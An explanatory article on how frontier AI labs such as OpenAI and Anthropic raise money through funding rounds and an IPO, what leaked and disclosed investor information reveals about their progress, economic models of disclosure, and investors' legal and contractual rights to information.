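# What fundraising and leaked investor documents reveal about AI companies' progress

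## How AI companies raise money and what outsiders can learn from it

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of their time. American examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Training and running these models requires chips, data centers and scarce staff, which the companies pay for partly with revenue and partly by selling shares to investors. A $6.6 billion share sale in October 2024 was among the largest in the history of American start-ups. Eighteen months later, OpenAI announced a share sale more than 18 times that size.

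Investors who commit such sums want to know what they are buying, and some of what companies tell them becomes public. People who follow AI progress read this information closely, because a company that keeps quiet about its next model may still have to discuss its revenue, data centers and plans. It is less clear how much outsiders can learn about the technology itself from those subjects.

### Selling shares in a private company

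A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and a private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. When a private company needs money, it usually holds a funding round, in which it creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors on the same terms. Successive rounds are often named in alphabetical order, as with Anthropic's Series F, G and H.

A lead investor negotiates the price and main terms with the company and usually invests one of the larger sums. Other investors then join on those terms. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Raises $6.6 Billion in Funds at $157 Billion Value* (2024), the venture capital firm Thrive Capital led OpenAI's October 2024 round with $1.3 billion, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft added about $750 million to the $13 billion it had already invested. The largest rounds now have several lead investors. When Anthropic (2026) announced its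 $65 billion Series H in May 2026, it named four lead investors, six co-leads and eighteen other "significant investors", as well as cloud companies and three makers of memory chips. Cloud and chip companies that invest in these rounds are called strategic investors because they are also suppliers, customers or rivals.

A company's share price is based on its valuation, which is how much the whole company is considered to be worth. The pre-money valuation excludes the new investment, while the post-money valuation includes it. If a company with N shares and its investors agree on a pre-money valuation of V dollars, each share costs V/N. An investment of I dollars then buys I ÷ (V/N) new shares. The post-money valuation is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of old and new shares, which equals V + I, so the new investors own I/(V + I) of the company.

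Anthropic's Series H raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The pre-money valuation was therefore $900 billion, and the new investors got 6.7% of the company (65/965). Someone who held 1% before the round held about 0.93% afterwards, worth $9 billion on paper both times. The $965 billion valuation comes from applying the share price agreed with the new investors to the whole company. New shares can also carry rights that older ones lack, in which case their price overstates what the older ones are worth.

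The distinction between pre-money and post-money valuations matters when comparing rounds. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. The fairer way to measure growth since then is to compare that figure with the new round's pre-money valuation of $900 billion, which gives a factor of about 2.4 in three and a half months. Using the new post-money valuation of $965 billion raises the factor to about 2.5, but that valuation includes $65 billion in cash from the new investors.

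Headline sums also need care, because they can include money that is conditional or was promised earlier. OpenAI closed a round on March 31, 2026 with $122 billion in "committed capital", meaning money that investors have promised to pay (OpenAI, 2026). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. But $35 billion of Amazon's investment depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Without this later part, known as a tranche, the round comes to $87 billion. Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier.

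In a funding round, investors' money goes to the company. When employees or early backers sell their shares, for instance in a tender offer (an organized sale at a set price), the money goes to the sellers, and the company has no more to spend on chips than before. Companies can also borrow. When OpenAI announced its March round, it also said that banks had increased its credit line to about $4.7 billion, none of which it had used yet.

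### From private to public

A company goes public when it first sells shares on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy them, through an initial public offering (IPO). In the United States, the company must first file a prospectus, on a form called the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. It may start by submitting a confidential draft, which outsiders may know about but cannot read. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, four days after announcing its Series H, that it had submitted a confidential draft and had not set the number of shares or the price.

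According to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026), in November Anthropic proposed a range of $70 to $78 a share, then enlarged the offering by about 19% to 980 million shares and priced them at $83, for a total of $81.3 billion. A private placement, a sale to chosen investors outside the public offering, was to bring in another $26 billion.

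Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reported that the valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that do not yet exist but that employees and others have a right to acquire. Anthropic did not explain in May how it had counted shares for the $965 billion valuation, so the increase from that figure to $1.5 trillion is only approximate. The sum raised in a listing can also change after the listing day. The rocket company SpaceX raised $75 billion at its IPO in June 2026, and the total rose to $85.7 billion when the banks handling the sale used their option to buy extra shares.

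A private company in the United States can sell shares to institutions and wealthy individuals without publishing any accounts. Once it goes public, it has to publish accounts every quarter, and its share price changes every trading day.

### The financings since October 2024

Most of the figures for completed rounds come from the companies. Anthropic (2025) announced its Series F, led by the investment firm ICONIQ, in September 2025. OpenAI's March 2025 round appears in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026).

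Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's latest round, by contrast, comes from unnamed people. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, relayed a Bloomberg report that investors wired the first $11 billion on November 6, 2026, with up to $9 billion to follow. The company had aimed in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026), which drew on the *Financial Times*, and on December 1 it was still looking for the money to follow the first $11 billion.

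| Date | Company | Sum | Valuation | Sum as share of valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6bn | $157bn post-money | 4.2% | Bloomberg |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40bn | $300bn post-money | 13.3% | The Energy Mag |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn | $183bn post-money | 7.1% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn post-money | 7.9% | Anthropic |
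| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn, partly conditional | $852bn post-money | 14.3% | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn post-money | 6.7% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (stock market listing) | $81.3bn | about $1.5tn, fully diluted | 5.4% | The Business Times |
| Still open on December 1, 2026 | OpenAI | $20bn sought | $1.25tn | 1.6% | The News International |

Anthropic's four financings total about $189 billion in under fifteen months, before the private placement. In September 2025 its valuation was well below the $300 billion that OpenAI had reached half a year earlier, but by May 2026 it had passed OpenAI's latest figure. In every row, investors buying at most about a seventh of the company set the price for all of it.

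### Five kinds of progress

An AI company's progress can mean several things, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about another.

Outsiders can most easily learn about the ability of models already on sale, because anyone with a subscription can test them, so investor documents add least on this subject. Anthropic had been selling its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, for a week when it announced in February 2026 that the model ranked first on GDPval-AA, a test of office work in fields such as finance and law.

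Outsiders have a harder time judging the ability of unreleased models. A lab trains and tests a model before releasing it, so at any time its best model may be one that nobody outside the lab has used. Such models also count toward a company's capability lead, the margin by which its best model exceeds its rivals' best. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a test result for an unreleased model in the four announcements of their funding rounds from September 2025 to May 2026.

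Both gave more detail on plans, but few dates. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it was building a "superapp" to combine ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and web browsing, and that it was developing its own chip with the semiconductor company Broadcom. It gave no date for either, but it forecast that business customers, who then accounted for more than 40% of revenue, would bring in as much as consumers by the end of 2026.

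The available figures for compute, the computing power used to train and run models, are awkward to use because they measure electricity or dollars. In May 2026, Anthropic gave its figures in gigawatts of data center electricity (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). It had signed for up to five gigawatts with Amazon and five more with Google and Broadcom, and for access to SpaceX's chips. The best-known figure for OpenAI is more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments, which Deutscher took from a July report by the technology news site The Information. None of these figures shows how much computing power is running now. Anthropic also gave no delivery dates and did not say how it would split the capacity between training new models and serving customers, which would be the most useful detail for forecasting its next model.

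The announcements include plenty of information about commercial demand. Anthropic's annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was over $5 billion in August 2025, $14 billion in February 2026 and above $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month in March 2026, or $24 billion a year at that pace, and more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. Demand is somewhat related to how capable a company's models are. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that growth had been slow in the first half of the year and picked up after the company launched its model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. But he also credited a new office product and coding tools, and a company can win customers through price or convenience even if its model is no better than its rivals'.

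### Disclosure, leak and signal

Outsiders learn about a private company through disclosures, leaks and signals. In a disclosure, the company itself tells the public. In a leak, an investor, an employee or someone else who has seen relevant documents passes the information on. A signal is an inference that an outsider draws from a price or an action.

A disclosure, a leak and a signal all appear in two paragraphs that Fortune (2024) published on the day of OpenAI's $6.6 billion round. OpenAI disclosed that more than 250 million people used ChatGPT every week. It did not publish its financial results, so Fortune used leaked figures reported by the *New York Times*, which put revenue at $300 million for August and projected $11.6 billion for the following year. Based on that projection, Fortune calculated that the $157 billion valuation was about 13 times the next year's revenue, compared with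 5.3 times for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and roughly 16 for Nvidia. The multiple is a signal that investors expected growth to continue well beyond the coming year, but its accuracy depends on the leaked projection.

Leaked figures can be quite accurate. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that its revenue had reached $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024, which fits well with the leaked figure of $300 million for that August. The Information reported the same projection of $11.6 billion, a projection of $25.6 billion for 2026, and an estimate that the company might burn through $5 billion in 2024. Even the investors' names came from a leak. O'Brien (2024), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding*, got them from a source who was not authorized to speak publicly.

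Companies sometimes confirm a leaked figure without stating it. In November 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company's current funding round valued it at almost one and a half times its March valuation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). The *Financial Times* had already reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 1.47 times the March figure of $852 billion.

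But even an accurate leak can mislead if the company's own number is wrong. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, wrote that OpenAI told investors in September 2026 to expect annualized revenue of $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month before. A reporter who accurately published the leaked August figure would still have misinformed readers.

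Signals, such as a share price, are harder for a company to slant than its own statements, but they usually have several possible causes. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading at $97.17, more than 17% above the offer price. The buyers may have expected better models or faster sales. They may also have been competing for scarce stock, since the offering covered only about one in eighteen of the company's shares.

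## Why asking for money means giving information away

A lab that sells shares knows far more about its models than investors do. It can narrow the gap by telling them more, but what it tells them may also reach rivals. Economists worked out the main consequences of this problem between the 1960s and the 1980s.

### Selling what the buyer cannot inspect

Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he no longer needs to pay. Legal rights over an invention help only in part, because lawyers cannot easily define an item of information precisely enough to separate it from similar items, any productive use reveals some of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. A buyer who cannot inspect information before buying it may pay what similar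 information was worth on average in the past.

An investor in an AI lab usually has no use for the lab's training methods. But the lab's shares are worth more if those methods are good, so the investor has the same trouble judging the methods as someone buying them would. A strategic investor that builds its own models could also use what it learns, which makes Arrow's problem worse. Arrow noted that companies relied far more on their own funds than on selling shares, and a lab that could fund itself would have little to explain to investors.

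*Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation* (Leland and Pyle, 1977) argues that investors can't rely on what founders say about their own projects, because founders have too much to gain from exaggerating and outsiders may find the truth expensive or impossible to check. Investors who cannot tell projects apart will pay a price based on their average quality. Owners of poor projects are happy to sell at that price, which lowers the average, and good projects may then fail to raise money.

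Leland and Pyle's answer was that investors can watch how much of the company a founder keeps. A founder with a large stake has a lot of wealth tied up in one risky venture, and that sacrifice makes sense only if the venture is good. In their main example, a project that costs K to set up has a market value of

V(α) = K + bZ[−ln(1 − α) − α] / (1 + r)

where α is the fraction the founder keeps, b measures the founder's dislike of risk, Z is the risk specific to the project and r is the riskless interest rate. If the founder keeps nothing, investors value the project at its cost. The expression in square brackets is about 0.19 for a founder who keeps half and 1.40 for one who keeps 90%, so the larger stake earns a premium over cost about seven times as high.

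A founder's stake shows confidence without revealing the reasons for it to rivals. However, the founder bears more risk than would be necessary if investors could see the facts. The stake is also a weak signal for a company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars, because each round shrinks the founders' percentage regardless of what they believe about their models.

### Why silence can look like weakness

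A company can also make claims that investors are able to check. Grossman (1981) showed in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that if checking costs nothing and sellers cannot lie, a seller will end up revealing everything, even if there is only one seller. His example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six, buyers should assume that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. Likewise, they should assume that a box with no label is empty.

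Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer in his analysis can tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer cannot verify what facts the salesman has, which is the usual situation with AI labs, but did not pursue it. An investor who hears nothing about an unreleased model cannot tell whether the lab has a disappointing one, an excellent one or none at all, so silence is much weaker evidence than an unlabelled box.

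Milgrom examined a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a lab shows investors five test results out of fifty, they should assume that the other forty-five are no better than the worst of the five.

Claims also have to be specific enough to check. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check this, because "best" is too vague, and a listener might need four years of medical training to understand the doctor's actual contribution. A lab's claim to have the world's most capable model is similarly hard to check unless the lab names a test.

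When quality is too hard to describe or verify, Grossman's seller can instead offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. Amazon's conditional $35 billion for OpenAI is a little like a warranty, because Amazon keeps the money if OpenAI meets neither condition.

### What changes when rivals learn too

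Disclosure is free in Grossman's apple example and in Milgrom's sales model. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a fixed cost of disclosure, which could be the harm a company suffers when competitors also learn the information. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes the result that the company discloses only news better than a certain threshold, which rises with the cost.

Suppose, in the apple example, that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, and that labelling it costs the seller the value of 10 apples. If sellers with fewer than t apples stay silent, an unlabelled box contains t/2 apples on average, and buyers pay for that many. A seller with exactly t apples gets t − 10 by labelling the box and t/2 by leaving it blank. These are equal when t is 20. Only sellers with more than 20 apples therefore label their boxes, and a blank box sells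 for the price of 10 apples instead of nothing.

A disclosure can do a company less harm if it comes later. Zhu suggests in lecture slides that this may help explain why companies report some figures late. An AI lab could likewise wait to describe a training method until its rivals have found it for themselves.

Verrecchia assumed that disclosure has a cost. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) derives that cost from competition between companies trying to complete an innovation. In the model, a company can convince investors only by revealing knowledge that its rivals can use, which makes its remaining knowledge less valuable. In an earlier version with the same title (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980), a company that instead leaves investors unaware of its prospects has to sell its shares for less than they are worth.

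A company may therefore reveal part of what it knows. This can convince investors because a company that knows a lot can give some of it away and still be ahead, while one that knows little would lose most of its chance of winning.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab needs to raise $30 billion. After the round it will be worth $300 billion if it is strong and $60 billion if it is weak. The lab knows which it is, but investors think the two are equally likely. Competition among investors makes them pay a fair price on average.

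If both kinds of lab stay silent, investors value any lab at the average, $180 billion. A strong lab then has to sell one sixth of itself (30/180). Its existing owners keep five sixths of $300 billion, which is $250 billion. If investors had known the lab was strong, the owners would have sold only a tenth and kept $270 billion. Silence therefore costs them $20 billion. The investors gain that amount if the lab turns out to be strong and lose as much if it is weak.

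Now suppose the strong lab can prove its strength, but its value falls by L when rivals learn from the proof. The company is then worth $300 billion − L, the new investors get shares worth $30 billion, and the existing owners keep $270 billion − L. The existing owners would keep $250 billion if every lab stayed silent, so the proof leaves them better off only if L is below $20 billion.

If investors instead expect every strong lab to disclose, they take silence as a sign of weakness and value a silent lab at $60 billion. A strong lab that stayed silent would have to sell half of itself, and its owners would keep only $150 billion, so disclosure is worthwhile for any L below $120 billion.

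| What the lab does | Valuation investors give it | Share sold | Strong lab's owners keep | Weak lab's owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, as all labs do | $180bn | 16.7% | $250bn | $50bn |
| Stays silent when investors expect strong labs to disclose | $60bn | 50% | $150bn | $30bn |
| Proves its strength | $300bn − L | 30/(300 − L) | $270bn − L | cannot do this |

If L is between $20 billion and $120 billion, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what investors expect. A strong lab gains nothing by speaking up when all the others are silent, or by staying silent when investors expect it to speak. In this range, the owners of strong and weak labs alike would be better off if every lab stayed silent. But a strong lab cannot bring that about alone if investors have come to expect proof.

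The range is so wide partly because the example has only two kinds of lab. If a lab were equally likely to be worth any amount from $60 billion to $300 billion, the only stable outcome for any L above $20 billion would be for every lab to stay silent. If L were $10 billion, labs worth more than $120 billion would disclose and the others would stay silent, much like the sellers of apples.

A lab that needs more money has a stronger reason to disclose information. With the two values held fixed, if every lab stays silent, the strong lab's owners lose I × (300/180 − 1), where I is the sum raised. This is two thirds of the sum, or $10 billion on a $15 billion round and $30 billion on a $45 billion round.

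By the same formula, if a lab is worth a quarter more than investors think, its owners would lose about $1.7 billion in a round the size of OpenAI's $6.6 billion one in October 2024, and about $30 billion in one the size of its $122 billion round in March 2026. But the harm from helping rivals probably also grows with the company's value. If it grows in proportion, a lab's reason to disclose information depends on the fraction of the company that investors are buying. By that measure, OpenAI had the most reason to disclose in March 2026 and the least in its latest round.

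Silence costs a lab's owners less when the lab has a good reputation. If investors in the example were already 90% sure that the lab was strong, they would value it at $276 billion without any proof, and silence would cost its owners $2.6 billion instead of $20 billion. This may be how some new labs with well-known founders have raised billions of dollars while saying little.

### Do shared investors help rivals?

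L depends on how much of what investors learn reaches competitors. Information could pass through an investor with shares in both a company and its competitor. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape* (2024) reported that the share of start-ups with a venture capital investor in common with another company in their industry rose from less than 10% in 1995 to more than 50% in 2018. Amazon, for example, has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

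The most detailed evidence on leakage comes from *Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues, 2015), a study of all 147 venture-backed American start-ups that made devices for minimally invasive surgery and opened between 1986 and 2007. Such founders tell investors a great deal about their technology, and venture capitalists are reluctant to sign confidentiality agreements. One interviewee said venture capitalists are "reselling what they've learned from other companies to the new company."

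The researchers counted the devices that each start-up got past the US Food and Drug Administration each year, 734 in all. They then checked whether the number differed when a start-up's investor also backed a direct competitor, allowing for differences in age, funding, patents and other factors. Start-ups that shared an investor with one competitor had 30% fewer new devices a year. The difference was 34% for start-ups that had received the shared investor's money before their competitors did, and 55% if the investor had funded the competitor in more rounds than the start-up. There was practically no difference if the investor had funded the start-up in more rounds.

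These numbers are less reliable than they seem. The researchers inferred the leaks from product approvals rather than observing them directly. They also measured competitors on a logarithmic scale, where going from none to one counts for much more than going from one to two. On that scale, a second competitor would reduce new devices by only about another 5%. When the researchers used the plain number of competitors instead, the relationship was not statistically significant. A comparison of matched start-ups before and after funding showed an effect in the same direction, but it was significant only at the 10% level.

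Investors can also hurt one of their companies without leaking anything. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) used data on individual projects at pharmaceutical start-ups and found that venture capitalists with stakes in competing companies held back projects and withheld money at the company that was behind. In an early abstract, they put the share of start-ups with an investor in a close competitor at 39%.

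One benefit of this is that two companies spend less on the same research. Knowledge at Wharton explained that investors can move the lagging start-up to a project that does not overlap with the leader's. But the effects were also stronger where there was already little competition, which suggests that investors were partly protecting the surviving project's market power. Li and colleagues concluded that shared ownership makes innovation more efficient overall but also has social costs.

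Leccese (2025) also found that the order of investment matters. Start-ups raised more capital if their investor had already backed a company in the same business area. The company backed first was usually at a disadvantage, unless both investments came in the same year. This is partly because investors learn from their first investment and choose a better company the next time. This learning could produce some of the pattern in surgical devices even if nobody passed on a secret.

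The small companies in these studies depended heavily on a few investors. A frontier lab with dozens of investors competing for its shares can turn some away, or limit by contract what an investor in a rival may see. But a leak from a lab could do more damage, since a cloud company that trains its own models can use technical information directly.

### Showing strength without showing the method

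An AI lab can let investors try an unreleased model, or ask an outside tester to run it on new problems, without telling anyone how it trained the model. Bhattacharya and Ritter's economic model therefore fits AI labs badly in one important respect, because it assumes that a company cannot convince investors without giving its rivals useful knowledge. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) distinguishes between information that hurts a company when it gets out and information that does not. Disclosing a training method would clearly hurt a lab, while disclosing a test score may do little damage.

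A demonstration can still do a lab some harm, because rivals who hear about it learn that the ability is achievable and roughly how soon customers might have it, which may change what they work on. For some labs, though, publicity could be worth more than secrecy because it could attract staff and customers or discourage a competitor. L would then be negative, and a strong lab would disclose even if it did not need money.

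The models also don't account for labs raising money repeatedly. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never meet again, to give the seller the strongest temptation to mislead. Anthropic announced three private rounds between September 2025 and May 2026, so an exaggeration in one could hurt it in the next. A lab that raises money repeatedly can also sell a small stake while saying little, then reveal more before it needs a large sum.

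Public companies seem to time their share sales in a similar way. *The Effect of Information Releases on the Pricing and Timing of Equity Issues* examined American companies that issued shares between 1978 and 1983 and found that sales clustered after earnings announcements, when investors were best informed. A new model can serve the same purpose for an AI lab as an earnings announcement, because investors can test it and the lab has already accepted that rivals will too.

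## What investors have a right to be told

Securities law and contracts with investors partly determine how much a company reveals, although the models above assume that the company decides for itself. The law requires very little disclosure from a private company, and the usual contracts are mostly about money rather than technology.

### The legal minimum

A private company can usually avoid filing a prospectus by relying on a set of exemptions called Regulation D, which lets it raise any amount from accredited investors. Broadly, these are institutions and people with high incomes or more than $1 million in wealth besides their home. The company does not have to give these buyers any specific information. If it also sells to buyers who do not qualify, it must give them a set package of financial and other information. It also files a short public notice, Form D, with the amount sold and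 the names of its directors and executives, but it can decline to give even a rough figure for revenue. Separate rules cover public companies and shares that employees receive.

Whatever the company does tell investors must not mislead them. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids false statements about material facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving out a material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this ban on half-truths does not cover pure silence. A lab whose next model has turned out badly would therefore mislead investors by saying that training is going to plan, but would probably break no rule by not discussing the model at all. Courts have sometimes expected more openness, however, from a company that trades in its own shares.

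The law therefore puts a lab in roughly the position of the sellers in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, who can keep quiet but cannot lie. The main difference is that a lab also makes forecasts, and a forecast that turns out wrong is not a false statement if the company honestly believed it. Investors would thus find it hard to challenge much of what a lab tells them about future models and revenue.

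### What the standard contract adds

Investors who want more than this have to negotiate for it. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), a trade body for American venture capital firms, publishes a template agreement with optional clauses. The template, *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), reserves most information rights for "major investors", who hold at least a certain number of shares, counting those of affiliated funds. It leaves the number blank, with a note advising that it be high enough to spare the company burdensome reporting but low enough to include investors who really need the information. According to *Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the threshold means a company has to share details with only a handful of its investors.

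| What a major investor receives | When | Optional parts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts | Within 180 days of the end of the year | An audit; a comparison with the budget |
| Quarterly accounts, unaudited | Within 45 days of the end of the quarter | A statement of stockholders' equity |
| Numbers of shares and options of each kind | Within 45 days of the end of the quarter | None |
| Monthly accounts, unaudited | Within 30 days of the end of the month | The whole clause |
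| Budget and business plan for the year, once the board approves them | "As soon as practicable" | A deadline for preparing them |

The budget is probably the most useful of these documents for forecasting AI progress, because it covers the coming year month by month. If a lab planned to spend far more on compute from March onward, an investor might guess that it would start training a large model then. But the budget only has to include balance sheets, income statements and cash flows, so a lab need not separate the cost of training new models from the cost of serving customers.

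Major investors can also visit the company, examine its books and question its officers, at their own expense and during business hours. The company does not have to create new material for them, and it can withhold anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential information. Private companies treat nearly all of their records as confidential, so this exception could cover most of what investors would otherwise have a right to see.

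Some investors negotiate for more information. Built In's *Founder Cheatsheet* describes a right to any further information an investor reasonably requests about a company's finances, business or prospects, again with an exception for trade secrets. The NVCA template has an optional clause for a board observer, who attends board meetings without a vote and receives the same papers as the directors. The company can exclude the observer or withhold papers if the observer's access would be likely to reveal trade secrets or put the company at a competitive disadvantage.

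None of these clauses entitles an investor to the test results of an unreleased model. Test results are not part of a company's accounts, and a lab can refuse to show them during an inspection by treating them as confidential. An investor also cannot insist that the lab run a new test, because that would mean creating new material. A board observer has the best chance of seeing test results, because directors deciding when to release a model would probably want to see them. But the company could withhold them from the observer as trade secrets.

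Actual agreements can differ from the template. The law firm Stradley Ronon notes in *Confidentiality Is Key in Stockholder Information Rights* that even some early-stage deals do not use the NVCA's forms. A company investing billions of dollars can ask for a demonstration of an unreleased model and walk away if it does not get one. Whether the lab agrees depends on how badly it needs the money.

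### Who can pass information on

Investors who receive information under the NVCA template must keep it confidential and use it only to monitor their investment or make decisions about it. They can still share it with their lawyers and accountants, with potential buyers of their shares who accept the same duty, and with their own partners and shareholders in the ordinary course of business. An optional clause adds prospective partners. If twenty major investors each shared a budget with fifty people, a thousand people outside the company could see it without anyone breaking the agreement. Sharing this widely makes leaks more likely and their sources harder to trace.

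Some investors are public bodies, such as state pension funds, which may have to release documents under freedom of information laws. An optional clause in the template denies these bodies a major investor's rights if they get their shares through another investor's right to buy into a new round. Another optional clause is meant for foreign investors who want to avoid a US national security review. It keeps certain technical information from them but still allows them to receive financial information.

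Competitors are a more common worry. The template lets a company deny accounts and inspections to an investor that competes with it. However, a financial firm does not count as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of each rival and cannot appoint anyone to a rival's board. Under these terms, a venture capital fund could own 15% of one lab and still receive the accounts of another. A note says that most large venture funds expect the contract to exempt them by name, and advises caution about strategic investors that may actually compete with the company.

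### Small shareholders and special-purpose vehicles

An investor below the threshold for major investors receives much less. Under the NVCA template, it can ask once a quarter for the numbers of shares and options, to work out what percentage of the company it owns. Delaware, where many American start-ups are incorporated, gives shareholders a right to inspect a company's books for a proper purpose. But investors who sign the template give up this right until the company goes public.

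Some people invest through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate business set up to hold a particular investment, such as shares in one lab. These members own parts of the vehicle, and the vehicle owns the shares. Under the template, the company owes information only to the vehicle, and when the vehicle gives up its right to inspect the books, it does so on behalf of its members too. If the vehicle is large enough to receive accounts, its manager may share them with members, but the template does not require this.

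Many vehicles would probably be too small. One that bought $50 million of Anthropic shares at the price set in May 2026 would have owned about 0.005% of the company. SmartAsset described the pre-listing market for such indirect stakes in Anthropic as limited and opaque, and warned of uncertainty about ownership rights. A person could therefore have an indirect stake in Anthropic and know little more about the company than what newspapers report.

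### What cloud companies can see

Under the NVCA template, a company can withhold its financial statements from an investor that competes with it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own AI models, but their deals with the labs they invest in have given them far more than financial statements.

The best evidence is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law. The agency ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and the three cloud companies to provide information about their partnerships, which they did through September 2024. The published report leaves out trade secrets and many names, so readers often cannot tell which company a finding is about. Many findings apply to "at least one" partnership and may not hold for the others.

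More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology, which could include models, training methods or source code. In some cases the cloud company could also test or sell what it received. Early in one partnership, proposals for collaboration included sharing insights into the algorithms for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. In Bhattacharya and Ritter's model, a lab would be expected to guard these kinds of facts most closely.

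At least one partnership also let employees spend most of their time working on teams at the other company. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for sharing information about technology and intellectual property. They may well learn things that a lab would never write down for an investor, such as which experiments failed.

Other terms gave cloud companies an early view of a lab's plans. At least one lab could not release a new model through its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud, so the partner would need to know about the release in advance. At least one partnership also entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Labs helped design their partners' AI chips, which involves discussing what future models will require. One cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" that showed what AI infrastructure would be needed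 over several years.

Cloud companies also saw commercial information more often than an ordinary investor would. At least one tracked its partner's revenue weekly, whereas the NVCA template entitles investors to monthly accounts at most.

Some of the cloud companies wanted to use what they learned to build their own models. One described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive, and at least one planned to train its models on the outputs of its partner's models. Another document described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. The FTC staff did not measure how much any cloud company's models improved as a result, but they had more direct evidence that information reached a competitor than Pahnke and colleagues had for surgical devices.

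### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft and OpenAI have published more detail about their arrangement. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms under which it held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company and would have rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It would also have rights to OpenAI's research, defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, through 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

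The research rights covered models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use, so Microsoft had a claim to what the standard contract leaves out. But these were rights to use intellectual property. The announcement did not mention how soon OpenAI had to hand over a new model or how fully it had to explain it, so Microsoft could have been entitled to a model and still have learned about it late.

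If the panel confirmed in 2028 that OpenAI had built AGI, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products but lose its research rights, which cover new methods and models kept for internal use. At that point, OpenAI could have an unusually large lead in models it had not released.

It is unclear whether the research rights still exist. In a joint statement with OpenAI that also discussed OpenAI's partnership with Amazon, Microsoft confirmed that it still had an exclusive license and access to OpenAI's models and products. Under a later amendment, public by late April 2026, Microsoft kept its license through 2032 but gave up exclusivity. The announcement of the amendment did not mention research or internal models. According to the announcement, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Under the October terms, the payments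 would have ended once the panel confirmed AGI.

Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. It gave up the seat while competition regulators were examining the companies' relationship. According to the FTC, a company spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

### Investing for the sake of access

Information can be the main reason to invest. Elon Musk was an early investor in DeepMind, a British AI company that Google bought in January 2014. In June 2014, he told CNBC that he had not invested in DeepMind or Vicarious, another AI company, to make a return. "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on," he said (Weiss, 2014, *Elon Musk*). Fortune (2017) reported that he had invested because he was worried about the dangers of AI.

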